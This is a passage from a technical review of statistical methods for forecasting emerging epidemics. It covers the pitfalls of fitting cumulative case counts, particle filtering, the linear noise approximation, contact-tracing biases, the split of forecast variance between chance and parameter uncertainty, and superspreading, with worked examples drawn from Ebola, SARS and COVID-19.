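Many early analyses of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa fitted a deterministic model to the cumulative number of cases. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) tested this practice on simulated outbreaks with a known R. They used a stochastic model to generate 500 series of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, then fitted the deterministic version separately to the weekly counts and to the cumulative counts. Both fits gave about the right R on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from the cumulative counts contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

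Errors in a running total accumulate. If laboratories miss ten cases in the third week, every later total is also ten too low. Standard fitting methods assume that the error in each point is independent, so they treat ten overlapping weekly totals as ten separate pieces of evidence. Running totals also look smooth, and when they follow the fitted curve closely, there seems to be very little noise. King and colleagues recommend fitting models that include chance to weekly counts instead of running totals.

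Taylor and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the growth rate of the reported cases.
2. Choose a candidate value of R and simulate 10,000 random outbreaks with it.
3. Measure the growth rate of each simulated outbreak in exactly the same way.
4. Keep the candidate R if the real growth rate lies within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.

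The confidence interval consists of the values of R that pass. The table compares the results with an early analysis by Althaus, which used a deterministic model, and with estimates by the WHO Ebola Response Team.

| Country | Althaus | WHO team | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.51 (1.50–1.52) | 1.71 (1.44–2.01) | 1.24 (1.04–1.42) |
| Liberia | 1.59 (1.57–1.60) | 1.83 (1.72–1.94) | 2.06 (1.93–2.27) |
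| Sierra Leone | 2.53 (2.41–2.67) | 2.02 (1.79–2.26) | 1.71 (1.40–1.82) |

The interval for Guinea widened from 0.02 to 0.38. The first and last intervals do not overlap in any of the three countries. The studies used different models and data, so the way they calculated the intervals is only part of the explanation, but the first intervals were too narrow to allow for such differences.

Taylor and colleagues call their intervals a lower bound on the uncertainty, because the simulations contain no reporting errors. They varied the infectivity profile by letting 10% to 40% of infections come from the bodies of people who had died. By their formula, this changes R by only about 0.1 when the growth rate is fixed. But they held the latent and infectious periods constant, and a different latent period could change R by more.

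They also found that running totals and separate counts gave similar intervals in their simulation method. This doesn't contradict King and colleagues, because the method doesn't use the closeness of the fit to set the width of the interval, so the artificial smoothness of a running total does little harm.

*Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* examines a related shortcut, adding independent random errors to each day of a deterministic curve and seeing how much the fitted parameters vary. For SIR outbreaks in a population of 1,000, with daily errors of 10%, the resulting 68% confidence regions contained the true parameters only 0 to 28% of the time. Regions based on full random simulations contained them 63 to 77% of the time. Larger errors are not a practical solution, because in one example they had to exceed about 80% of the case count before coverage became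 adequate.

The paper then tried errors drawn from real deviations between random outbreaks and the deterministic curve. These errors were the right size but were drawn independently for each day, and coverage was 5% at best. Independent errors cancel out over a few weeks, but a real outbreak that gets ahead of the deterministic curve or falls behind it early on tends to stay there. Shifting the whole curve in time and rescaling its height raised coverage to 60–79%. These tests used complete epidemic curves, so overconfidence can persist long after the first weeks.

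### Particle filtering on a short series

Fitting a random model directly requires the likelihood, which is hard to calculate because case reports leave much of the outbreak unseen. While counts are small, a program can keep track of every possibility. In an example by Rebuli and colleagues, an outbreak starts with one case and grows by two on the first day and three on the second, but the number of recoveries is unknown. The program calculates the probability of every combination of infections and recoveries at the end of day one, keeps the combinations that match the reported number of infections, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and continues from them to day two. The list of combinations becomes unmanageable as the outbreak grows.

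A particle filter, also called sequential Monte Carlo, replaces the full list with a random sample of possible outbreaks, called particles. Take a toy series with weekly steps. Two people are infected in week 0. Each infected person infects a Poisson-distributed number of people in the following week, with mean R, and nobody after that. Surveillance finds each infection with probability 1/2, and it finds two cases in week 1 and three in week 2. The likelihood of an R of 1.5, using only six particles, comes from the following steps:

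1. Simulate week 1. Each particle draws its number of infections from a Poisson distribution with mean 2 × 1.5, or 3. Suppose the draws are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6.
2. Weight each particle by the probability that surveillance would find exactly two of its infections. The weights are 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.234. Their average, 0.268, estimates the probability of the week 1 report.
3. Resample. Draw six new particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This might give 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 6. The particle with one infection has gone, since one infection can't produce two reports.
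4. Simulate week 2 from the new particles. Their means are now 3, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 6 and 9, and the draws might be 2, 5, 4, 6, 7 and 10. The probabilities of finding exactly three of these infections average 0.211.
5. Multiply the two averages. The estimated likelihood is 0.268 × 0.211, or 5.7%.

The toy series is simple enough that we can calculate the true likelihood exactly, and it is 4.7% for an R of 2. Six particles are far too few for a real analysis, which might use thousands. The exact calculation gives 2.2% for an R of 1 and 1.5% for an R of 3. The best estimate of R is between 1.5 and 2, but two weeks of reports do not rule out an R of 1, where the outbreak only just sustains itself, or an R of 3, where it triples every week.

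After another round of weighting, the particles also estimate how many people are infected now, including those surveillance missed. A projection can start from these particles. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use the same simple filters to estimate a changing R, make projections and calculate the probability of elimination. Its models resemble the toy series, except that past infections contribute to today's according to the generation interval.

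King and colleagues used a particle filter to fit a stochastic model to the Ebola counts. When they simulated the fitted model, its counts varied much more from week to week than the real counts from Guinea and Liberia. The model was therefore missing something, possibly the way the disease moved between local hotspots. A deterministic fit could easily have hidden this problem, because it treats any mismatch as reporting error.

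### The linear noise approximation

A particle filter has to simulate thousands of outbreaks for every candidate set of parameters. The linear noise approximation replaces them with a normal distribution, whose mean and variance follow ordinary differential equations. For the number of infectious people early in an SIR outbreak, with mean m and variance v, these are

dm/dt = rm

dv/dt = 2rv + (β + γ)m

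The mean follows the deterministic curve. In the second equation, the first term describes existing differences between outbreaks, which grow as the outbreaks do, and the second adds new chance infections and recoveries. At each new case count, a standard formula for normal distributions moves the mean towards the count and reduces the variance. The equations then give the mean and variance at the time of the next count.

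Zimmer, Yaesoubi and Cohen (2017), in *Likelihood Approach for Calibration of Stochastic Epidemic Models*, tested such a method on simulated outbreaks of a new virus, updating it with each week's diagnosed cases. In most scenarios it clearly outperformed a particle filter and two other methods. The particle filter uses the random model itself rather than a normal approximation, but it adds sampling noise, so its performance depends on how many particles it uses.

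The approximation is poor when there are very few cases. For an outbreak that starts with one infectious person, an R of 1.5 and a five-day infectious period, it gives a mean of 2.7 infectious people after ten days, with a standard deviation of 4.8. This puts 29% of the probability below zero, while the true probability of exactly zero is 56%. If the outbreak starts with 100 infectious people, the mean is 272 and the standard deviation 48, so negative values have almost no probability.

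Rebuli and colleagues found large errors in R when they used this type of approximation from the first case. They instead calculated the likelihood exactly up to 50 infections and then switched to the normal distribution, which gave estimates of R only 0.03 to 0.05 lower than the exact method. This saved little computing time in the two-week simulations because most of the data came before the switch, but it saves more as the number of cases grows.

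### Reporting delays and contact tracing

Reports grow at the same rate r as infections if surveillance always finds the same share of infections after the same range of delays. A change in that share distorts the estimate of r. For example, if a laboratory doubles its testing capacity over a week, a stable outbreak can appear to double.

Counts by date of first symptoms are also misleading, because many recent patients are not yet in the data. Suppose that new cases double every five days and that reports arrive after an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of five days. Only 18% of the people who fell ill yesterday are then in the data, compared with 86% of those who fell ill ten days ago. Reported onsets therefore appear to have peaked four or five days ago, even though new cases are still doubling every five days. Dividing each day's count by the share of cases expected to have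 been reported by now corrects this on average, but the estimates for the latest days remain very uncertain.

Britton and Scalia Tomba simulated the delay between infection and notification for an Ebola-like disease. When health authorities had received 4,500 notifications, another 1,900 people on average had been infected but not yet reported. Reported cases made up 70% of all infections, and between 68% and 72% in most simulations. So a forecaster who knows the growth rate and the distribution of delays can estimate the number of unreported infections quite accurately, at least when every case is eventually reported.

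Contact tracing can supply the generation interval, which case counts leave out, but the outbreak's growth biases this evidence too. Tracing usually starts with a new patient and looks back for the person who infected them. In a growing outbreak, most infectious people caught the disease recently, so tracers find too many short intervals. In an example with an R of 1.7 and a mean generation interval of 15 days, the traced intervals average 12.6 days. Using them with the correct growth rate r gives an R of 1.57. Weighting each traced interval of t days by e^(rt) restores the long intervals to their proper share.

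Excluding patients with several possible infectors, who made up about 75% of the traced Ebola patients, creates another bias. People who take longer to fall ill have more time for a second risky contact, so patients with only one possible infector tend to have short incubation periods. Britton and Scalia Tomba estimate a mean of 8.1 days in that group, compared with 11.4 for all patients. This bias lowers the estimate of R by 12%, and the two biases together lower it by 20%. They recommend including every patient and weighting each possible exposure by the probability that it caused the infection.

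Replacing generation intervals with serial intervals made almost no difference in the Ebola example. The two have the same mean, but serial intervals usually vary more. If their standard deviation were twice as large, the estimate of R would be about 10% too low.

These tracing errors lower the estimate of R, while survival bias raises it. It is risky to assume that the two cancel, because survival bias fades as cases accumulate, but the tracing errors last as long as the outbreak is growing.

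### Household and first-few-hundred studies

Ordinary surveillance data cover people who became ill but include little about those who were exposed and stayed well. Household studies cover both groups, because a field team identifies the first case in a home, follows everyone else who lives there, and notes who becomes infected and when. First-few-hundred studies extend this close follow-up to the first few hundred cases in a country and their contacts.

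Following people forward from the first case avoids the bias towards short intervals that comes from tracing backwards. It also reduces survival bias, because homes where the first case infected nobody remain in the data. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* points out that more frequent reports of symptoms and contacts may identify parameters that sparse observations cannot.

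The 2009 follow-up in Western Australia covered 232 household contacts. If 15% of such a group became infected, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, which is precise for the third week of an outbreak. This percentage is not R, because people also infect others at work, at school and on buses, and the study provides little information about how often. Small households also run out of susceptible people, which again shortens the observed intervals unless the analysis allows for it. The studies are therefore most valuable for estimating the infectivity profile, which can be combined with a growth rate from the wider case counts.

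### Treating the time shift as an unknown

A forecaster who prefers a deterministic model can still allow for early luck by estimating the time shift, τ, along with the other parameters. *Random time-shift approximation enables hierarchical Bayesian inference of mechanistic within-host viral dynamics* does this for viruses growing inside people, where tests detect nothing until the virus is already abundant. For each set of parameters, the method averages the likelihood over all possible shifts:

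P(data | parameters) = ∫ P(data | parameters, τ) f(τ | parameters) dτ

Here f is the distribution of the shift, derived from the branching process. R and the other parameters determine f, so the shift cannot vary freely in the fit. A very large lead or delay counts as evidence against parameter values that make it improbable.

In 50 simulated datasets of 100 people each, the 95% intervals for the shared parameters contained the true values 90 to 100% of the time. For one simulated person, shown as an example, the measurements greatly narrowed the range of plausible shifts. Fitting the model to COVID-19 tests from 163 people in professional basketball took about half an hour on a laptop, partly because a trained neural network supplied the distribution of the shift for any set of parameters.

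The same formula would work for an outbreak that surveillance discovers late, when hundreds of people are already infectious. But case counts from the later growth phase are not enough to separate the time shift from the date of the first infection. An outbreak that began 30 days ago and followed the deterministic curve looks the same as one that began 40 days ago and fell ten days behind it because of a slow start. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as the arrival date of an infected traveller or genetic data on the age of the outbreak. The virus study also had data from 163 separate infections, so data from people with many measurements could improve the estimates for those with few, whereas a new outbreak provides only one curve.

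The paper recommends considering exact stochastic methods when good data exist from the early growth phase, such as in an outbreak. If the first 30 cases are all recorded, replacing them with a shifted smooth curve would discard most of the information. A particle filter could use the date of every case.

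## How are chance and parameter uncertainty combined in one projection?

Fitting a model to early data gives a forecaster thousands of plausible combinations of R, the infectivity profile and the number of people infectious today. To get a projection, the forecaster simulates a possible future for each combination, using separate random draws for each, and counts how often each outcome occurs.

### The sampling procedure

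The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a set of parameters and a matching current state, such as the numbers of latent and infectious people, from their joint posterior distribution.
2. Run the random model from that state with those parameters until the outbreak dies out, reaches the switching threshold or gets to the last day of the forecast.
3. If it reaches the threshold, continue with the deterministic equations, using the same parameters.
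4. Turn infections into reported cases by drawing at random which infections surveillance finds and how long each report takes.
5. Save the whole run and start again from step 1, several thousand times.

In the city of ten million from the earlier examples, one draw might have an infection rate of 0.27 per day, a recovery rate of 1/7 and eight infectious people. With average luck, this outbreak would reach the threshold of 125 in about 22 days, but suppose this run takes 19. The deterministic equations then put the peak 86 days later, on day 105. If the run has 60 new infections in its second week and surveillance finds a quarter of infections, the draw in step 4 might give 13 reported cases for that week.

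A particle filter can supply the draws for step 1. Steyn and colleagues run their filter at 100 parameter sets from the posterior, with 1,000 particles for each, and pool the resulting 100,000 possible states. Pooling usually widens the range of current infections, because each parameter set implies a slightly different history. To project ahead, they treat future reports as missing data, move the particles forward with the random model, and draw reports from the results. Forecasts of a few weeks often don't require switching to deterministic equations.

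Runs that die out have to stay in the results as zeros, and the average has to be taken over the outcomes of the runs, not their parameters. On the cruise ship with hantavirus, the extinction probability with four infectious patients would have been 5% if R was 2.12 and 100% if R was 0.96. If both values are equally plausible, the combined probability is 52%. Averaging the two values of R first gives 1.54, and an extinction probability of only 18%.

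The same applies to epidemic curves. Runs peak on different dates, so the average curve is lower and flatter than a typical run. With growth rates as uncertain as in the worked example below, its peak is about a third lower than a typical run's. Hospitals should therefore plan using the distribution of peak heights across runs rather than the height of the average curve.

Boudreau and St-Onge calculate the joint distribution of past and future reports, then condition on the past ones, so they don't need simulation to make a forecast. They tested this method on 1,000 simulated outbreaks, using four weeks of reports to forecast the next two. Coverage was close to the stated level for every interval from 5% to 95%, although the simulated outbreaks came from nearly the same model used for the forecasts. For real influenza admissions in California, they estimated R and the size of the initial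 cluster together.

### Parameters and current infections belong together

The data link the growth rate r to the number of people infectious today, so a program that draws the two independently gets the wrong range. If reports cover infections only up to a week ago, the forecaster multiplies that week-old number by e^(7r) to reach today, so draws with a high r also have more infectious people today. If the standard deviation of r is 0.03 per day, the logarithm of infections two weeks from now has a standard deviation of 0.03 × 21, or 0.63. With independent draws it would be only 0.47, because the two errors would partly cancel, and the projected range would be a quarter too narrow.

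In other cases, independent draws make the range too wide. Suppose a forecaster knows that 100 people are infectious today, but has to estimate the growth rate r and the number infectious four weeks ago. If r is 0.113 per day, about 4.2 people were infectious then, and if r is 0.173, only 0.8 were. A program that draws the two values independently can pair the larger starting number with the faster growth, which gives 537 infectious people today, or the smaller number with the slower growth, which gives 19, even though the forecaster knows there are 100.

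The time shift τ causes a similar problem. Before there are any data, the right method is to draw τ from f(τ | θ), its full distribution given the chosen values of all the parameters, θ. Once an outbreak has grown, the case counts already reflect much of its early luck. In the example with an R of 2 and a mean infectious period of seven days, the shift from a single first case has a standard deviation of 9 days. After the outbreak reaches 125 infectious people, later chance events shift the curve by only about 1.1 days. A program that anchors its curve to today's 125 infectious people and then draws a new shift from the one-case distribution counts the early luck twice. Its 95% window for the peak is 35 days wide instead of about 4, and it implies that today's number of infectious people could be anything from 6 to 920.

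The correct distribution reweights each shift by how well it fits the data:

f(τ | data, θ) ∝ P(data | θ, τ) f(τ | θ)

Morris and colleagues suggest drawing many shifts from their distribution, f(τ | θ), weighting each by the probability of the data, and resampling. Another option is to find the best-fitting shift and centre a normal curve on it. *Random time-shift approximation enables hierarchical Bayesian inference of mechanistic within-host viral dynamics* uses this method to speed up its likelihood calculations, with errors below 10⁻⁷ in the cases checked. The simplest option for an outbreak is to start from the number of people infectious today and sample only the chance variation still to come.

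### Splitting the variance

A forecaster who wants to know whether better data would narrow the projection has to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Let X be the outcome of interest, such as the number of people infectious in two weeks. The law of total variance states that

Var(X) = E[Var(X | θ)] + Var(E[X | θ])

The first term is demographic randomness, the variance between outbreaks with identical parameters, averaged over the plausible parameters. The second is parameter uncertainty, the variance of the expected outcome from one parameter set to another. One random run per parameter set is enough for the projection itself, but the split needs several, since a single run doesn't show how much outbreaks with those parameters vary. (The averages of a few runs also vary by chance. To correct for this, subtract the first term, divided by the number of runs per set, from the variance of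 the averages.)

*Occupancy times for time-dependent stage-structured models* uses the same formula in ecology, for the time an organism spends in one stage of its life. The second term there comes from a changing environment, and almost all the variance was demographic. This is expected for a single individual, because chance differences average out only over many individuals.

Suppose an outbreak has an infection rate β of 2/7 per day and a recovery rate γ of 1/7 per day, so that R is 2 and r is 1/7, or 0.143, per day. Suppose also that n people are infectious today and that r has a standard deviation of 0.03 per day. Two weeks of perfect counts starting from 20 people gave roughly this precision in the earlier example. The 95% range for the doubling time is then 3.4 to 8.2 days.

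After t days, the variance due to chance, divided by the squared mean, is

(β + γ)(1 − e^(−rt))/(n(β − γ)) = 3(1 − e^(−t/7))/n

It rises at first and then levels off at 3/n. (The variance formula in the linear noise section of *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* agrees with this, but the second moment printed earlier in that paper lacks a factor of 2.) An error of 0.03 in r changes the expected number of infections by about 3% for each day of the forecast, so the relative variance due to r is approximately

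(0.03t)²

which keeps growing. The table gives the square roots of both, as percentages of the expected number. The last column divides the total standard deviation by the one that a deterministic model with uncertain r would report.

| Infectious today | Days ahead | From chance | From uncertain r | Total ÷ parameter-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 44% | 21% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 14 | 51% | 42% | 1.6 |
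| 10 | 28 | 54% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 7 | 14% | 21% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 14 | 16% | 42% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 28 | 17% | 84% | 1.02 |

Parameter uncertainty becomes a larger source of uncertainty than chance after about 17 days with 10 infectious people, and after about 4 days with 100. The approximation for r is rough at four weeks, where the distribution has a long upper tail, but a fuller calculation with a normally distributed r and a fixed recovery rate changes the 17 days only to 18.

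The example assumes that the forecaster knows how many people are infectious today. If the estimate of that number instead has a relative standard deviation of 30%, it adds a relative variance of 0.09 at every horizon. This is three times the most that chance can add to an outbreak with 100 infectious people, and the uncertainty in r takes ten days to add as much. Reporting noise matters mainly while counts are low. If each infection has an independent one-in-four chance of being reported, the number of reported cases has a relative standard deviation of 50% in a week with 12 infections and 5% in a week with 1,200.

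The dominance of parameter uncertainty doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.03. Suppose a forecaster estimates r by comparing two exact counts, one from D days ago and one from today, and then forecasts D days ahead. By the formula above, the error in the estimate depends on how many people were infectious at the first count, while the effect of future chance depends on how many are infectious now. Parameter uncertainty therefore contributes more variance than future chance by the same factor that the outbreak grew between the counts. If cases have risen tenfold, it contributes ten times as much. The uncertainty about r itself comes mostly from chance, at a time when the outbreak was smaller and chance had more effect. Future chance can dominate at that horizon only if r is known more precisely from elsewhere, such as from earlier outbreaks of the same disease.

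Uncertainty about r also raises the expected number of infections, because under exponential growth, raising r adds more infections than lowering it by the same amount removes. In the example, the mean after 28 days is about 42% higher than the number calculated from the best estimate of r alone. This may help to explain a result in *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026), which looks for the level of intervention that best balances the cost of intervening against the cost of infections. When the random SIR model also included parameter uncertainty, the best policy vaccinated more people and reduced contacts further.

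### The date of the peak

A small error in r has more time to accumulate before the peak. Suppose the city has ten million people, the recovery rate is known, and all the uncertainty in r comes from the infection rate. With ten people infectious today, the deterministic equations put the peak on day 96. If r is one standard deviation higher, the peak comes on day 81, and if r is one standard deviation lower, it comes on day 118. The table uses half the gap between day 81 and day 118 as the standard deviation of the peak date due to r.

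| Infectious today | Peak at best estimate | From chance | From uncertain r | Chance's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 112 | 9.0 days | 22 days | 14% |
| 10 | Day 96 | 4.7 days | 19 days | 6% |
| 100 | Day 80 | 1.2 days | 15 days | under 1% |

(The chance column covers only outbreaks that survive. A standard deviation of 0.03 with a single case would require good information from other outbreaks.)

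With ten infectious people, chance would matter as much as uncertainty about r only if the standard deviation of r fell to about 0.0075 per day. That means knowing the doubling time, which is just under five days, to within about six hours, and few forecasters know it that precisely at that stage.

Parameter uncertainty dominates even more for the height of the peak. Chance hardly changes the height in a city this large, but the same range of r corresponds to values of R from 1.79 to 2.21, which give peaks from 1.16 million to 1.89 million infectious people. A forecast that included only demographic randomness would make the peak height look almost certain.

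### Penn and colleagues' variance equation

Penn and colleagues, by contrast, argue that forecasts based only on parameter uncertainty greatly underestimate the risk of very large epidemics. They start with an equation for the variance due to chance alone.

They use the general branching process described earlier, in which L(a) and its density ℓ(a) describe the infectious period, and k(a) and ρ the rate of transmission. Let M(t) and V(t) be the mean and variance of the number of people infectious at time t in an outbreak that starts with one newly infected person. If ρ is constant and people infect others one at a time, the equation is

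V(t) = A(t) + ρ ∫₀ᵗ M(t − u)² k(u)(1 − L(u)) du + ρ ∫₀ᵗ V(t − u) k(u)(1 − L(u)) du

The first term, A(t), is the variance due to the length of the first person's infectious period, because someone who recovers late starts more chains of infection. Let m(u) be the expected number of people infectious at time t through those whom the first person infects in their first u days, so that m(u) = ρ ∫₀ᵘ M(t − a) k(a) da. Then

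A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ m(u)² ℓ(u) du + (1 − L(t))(1 + m(t))² − M(t)²

The integral covers outbreaks in which the first infected person recovers before time t. The middle term covers those in which that person is still infectious at t and so counts as one extra case. These two terms add up to the mean of the square, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance.

The second term in V(t) comes from the number and timing of the infections that the first person causes. A chain that starts after u days has an expected size of M(t − u) at time t, so early infections contribute the most. If one event, such as a party, can infect several people at once, this term depends on the mean of the squared number infected per event, so superspreading raises the variance.

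The third term is the variance within the chains that the first person starts. V appears on both sides, so the variance at one time depends on the variance of younger outbreaks, just as new infections depend on earlier ones.

The equation also comes from the law of total variance, with the first person's infectious period in place of the unknown parameters. A(t) is the variance of the expected outcome across possible infectious periods, and the other two terms add up to the average variance that remains once the infectious period is known.

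In the SIR model with an R of 2, the variance settles at 3 times the squared mean, as in the worked example with n equal to 1. Of that 3, the first person's infectious period contributes 1/3, the number and timing of their infections 2/3, and the chains that follow 2. Penn and colleagues likewise find that the third term soon dominates in a simulated epidemic with two waves. The second wave had a lower mean than the first but a higher variance, because chance differences from the first wave carried over into it. The third term consists of the first two terms again, for the people infected later, so it isn't a separate source of chance.

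For forecasts that begin midway through an outbreak, another equation in the paper adds variance because the dates of past infections are unknown, even if their number is known exactly. Ten people infected yesterday will infect others on a different schedule from ten people infected last week. The SIR model omits this variance because it gives all infectious people the same chances of infecting others in the future, however long ago they were infected.

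### SARS in Hong Kong and COVID-19 in Britain

Penn and colleagues forecast the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong from day 60. They held ρ, which they define here to have roughly the same scale as R, constant at the two ends of its 95% range, 0.38 and 0.83. Adding chance to parameter uncertainty made the forecast range 1.3 times as wide, but the range from parameter uncertainty alone already contained the true course of the epidemic.

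If the widths are proportional to standard deviations, chance accounted for about 41% of the forecast's variance. For a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval that is too narrow by a factor of 1.3 covers about 87% of outcomes. The shortfall is worth correcting, but the paper's description of it as a drastic underestimate seems too strong.

The simulations from the first day set the transmission rate to the upper end of its range on every day and produced epidemics over six times as large as the real one. Each daily value is plausible on its own, but the posterior probability that all of them are that high is very low. Drawing whole transmission histories from the joint posterior, as in step 1 of the procedure, would make such large epidemics rarer.

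The British example covers 31 January to 16 March 2020, when officials were deciding on control measures. Penn and colleagues used only parameters that were largely known at the time, including an R between 2 and 4 and a fatality rate of 0.9% of infections. They included superspreading in the model and treated the number of deaths so far as unknown. The range from parameter uncertainty alone again contained the actual number of deaths, but with chance included, the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many.

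In another simulation, all transmission stopped on 17 March. Some people already infected still died, and the upper end of the range was still 2.5 times the actual number of deaths. Because there were no new infections after that date, the width of the range came entirely from earlier chance events and from what happened to the people already infected.

A factor of four matters to a hospital, but the range of R matters far more. With the COVID-19 generation interval used earlier, which has a mean of 5.5 days, raising R from 2 to 4 multiplies the expected number of infections after 45 days by roughly 750. That range alone was too wide for a useful forecast in March 2020, whether or not the forecast included chance. Case counts or deaths would have ruled out most of the range and shown much of the effect of early chance events.

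### Which uncertainty dominates

In the worked example, parameter-only forecasts improve as the horizon lengthens, whereas Penn and colleagues say they become worse as the horizon lengthens or the epidemic grows. With ten infectious people, the parameter-only standard deviation is too small by a factor of 2.3 after one week but only 1.2 after four. The variance due to chance grows with the square of the mean, as they say, but the variance due to r grows with the square of both the mean and the time.

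Penn and colleagues explain that chance would play a smaller role if R stayed above 1 for a sustained period, but that this is rare because immunity, behaviour and control measures tend to keep R near 1. R is 2 throughout the worked example, while the SARS forecast began when R was already below 1. With 100 infectious people and a mean infectious period of seven days, chance alone produces a relative standard deviation after eight weeks of 17% if R is 2, 40% if R is 1 and 60% if R is 0.8. Chance matters more when cases are falling because fewer people are infectious. Even with an R of 0.8, chance matters as much as parameter uncertainty at eight weeks only if the standard deviation of r is about 0.011 per day or less. With an R of 2, that standard deviation would have to be about 0.003 per day or less.

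The claim holds for the first few cases, for forecasts of a week or two while case numbers are small, and for the end of an outbreak, but not for a growing epidemic with hundreds of infectious people and a poorly known growth rate. Governments usually ask for a forecast of the peak during this growth.

Studies with more detailed models mostly agree. *Simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic on the social network of Slovenia* removed one source of uncertainty at a time from its forecasts. In an uncontrolled epidemic, fixing the transmission parameters narrowed the forecast range the most, including the range for the peak. Fixing the initial infections and the social network helped only until about day 10. *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan, included demographic randomness in its forecasts, but their validity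 before the peak still seemed to depend largely on good parameter estimates.

Chance accounted for a larger share of the variance in a study of chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Meyer, Mendoza Guerrero and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of infectious disease outbreak severity*, fitted a random model to 86 outbreaks in populations of up to 138,000 people. They then simulated every combination of the 86 populations and 86 sets of parameter estimates, and split the variance of the results by source. The last column of the table shows the remainder, which is due to interactions between the parameters and the population's structure.

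| Outcome | Chance | Parameters | Population size and layout | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people infected | 15% | 54% | 14% | 17% |
| Peak weekly infections | 6% | 44% | 41% | 9% |
| Duration | 20% | 44% | 18% | 18% |
| Date of the peak | 34% | 41% | 11% | 14% |

Chance affects the date of the peak much more than its height, as the theory of time shifts predicts. Chance accounts for 34% of the variance in timing, much more than in the worked example, partly because these simulations represent predictions made before an outbreak begins, when none of its chance events have happened yet. Most of the variance due to parameters came from imprecise estimates rather than real differences between the populations.

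These splits cover only the uncertainties that a model includes. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) uses much the same sampling procedure for 14-day forecasts, holding the transmission rate at its latest estimate. Its forecasts predicted a turning point in early August poorly, and a simple statistical model that extrapolates from recent values did better around the peak.

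Transmission can also vary at random for whole groups of people at once, for example because of the weather or a large public event. *Plug-and-play inference for disease dynamics* found strong evidence for such variation in measles data from both large cities, such as London, and smaller populations. According to the paper, leaving this variation out can bias the parameter estimates and make the conclusions look too certain. Unlike demographic randomness, this variation doesn't average out as cases increase, so it adds the same relative uncertainty to an outbreak with 10,000 infectious people as to one with 100. A projection can include it by letting the transmission rate fluctuate at random within each run, in the deterministic phase as well as the random one.

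## Which assumptions do the projections depend on most?

Splitting a projection's variance into chance and parameters assumes that the model is correct. Most of the calculations so far also assume that people are equally susceptible, that they mix in one large population and that R stays the same. Which assumption matters most depends on the question. The probability of extinction depends strongly on superspreading. The height of the peak depends on differences in people's contacts and susceptibility, which are hard to estimate from early case counts. Beyond a few weeks, changes in transmission can matter more than either superspreading or these differences.

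### Superspreading

Modellers usually describe superspreading with a negative binomial distribution for the number of people each case infects. It has a mean of R, a dispersion parameter k and a variance of R + R²/k, so a small k means that a few people cause most infections. The SIR model corresponds to a k of 1, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as k grows. The extinction probability from one case, q, is the smallest solution of

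q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The table gives the results for an R of 2.

| Distribution | Cases who infect nobody | Extinction from one case | Cases needed to bring extinction below 5% | Average size of surviving outbreaks ÷ mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 20% | 2 | 1.3 |
| k = 1 (SIR) | 33% | 50% | 5 | 2.0 |
| k = 0.3 | 54% | 74% | 10 | 3.8 |
| k = 0.1 | 74% | 89% | 26 | 9.1 |

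With the same R, a single imported case starts a lasting outbreak 80% of the time in the first row and 11% in the last. Surviving outbreaks in the last row also get a large head start, about three doublings on average, because an outbreak with such a low k rarely survives without an early superspreading event. Their sizes also vary somewhat more. If generations do not overlap, the standard deviation among surviving outbreaks is 77% of the mean for the Poisson distribution and 119% for a k of 0.1. Superspreading therefore changes the odds of an epidemic much more than it widens the range of dates for one that takes off.

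Chance also takes longer to average out when k is smaller. When n people have just been infected, chance from then on adds a relative variance of about 3/n if k is 1 and 21/n if k is 0.1. The switching threshold should be seven times as high when k is 0.1 to give the same precision, or about 875 infectious people instead of 125 in the city of ten million.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* fitted this kind of branching process to the numbers of imported and local cases in different countries. With an R of 2.5, it estimated k at about 0.1 (range 0.05 to 0.2), so roughly 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the infections. Over that range of k, the probability that one case starts a lasting outbreak runs from 7% to 24%. With k fixed at 0.1, raising R from 2 to 3 increases the probability only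 from 11% to 16%, so k was the more important unknown for a country with its first imported case.

Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, examined how errors in the whole distribution affect the extinction probability. For each pair of R and k, they made tiny random changes to the probabilities of infecting nobody, one person, two people and so on, then measured the relative change in the extinction probability. They repeated this 1,000 times. When k is above about 0.3, the extinction probability is most sensitive near an R of 1, where epidemics first become possible. When k is lower, the sensitivity peaks at a higher R, because with strong superspreading the probability of an epidemic rises slowly as R passes 1, so a small error there makes little difference. Why the change comes at about 0.3 remains an open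 question.

Their sensitivity score does not measure how uncertain a real forecast is. Of the five outbreaks they list, influenza in Italy in 2009 has the highest score, but its epidemic probability has the narrowest range, 37% to 42%, because R and k were known precisely. COVID-19 in China has a much lower score and a wider range, 6% to 21%. The score also divides by the extinction probability, which is close to 1 when the epidemic probability is small, so a large relative error in the epidemic probability looks minor. Boudreau and colleagues write that a k below about 0.3 makes a small outbreak certain for most values of R. Their own range for COVID-19 contradicts this, and even a 6% risk per imported case becomes 71% after 20 such cases.

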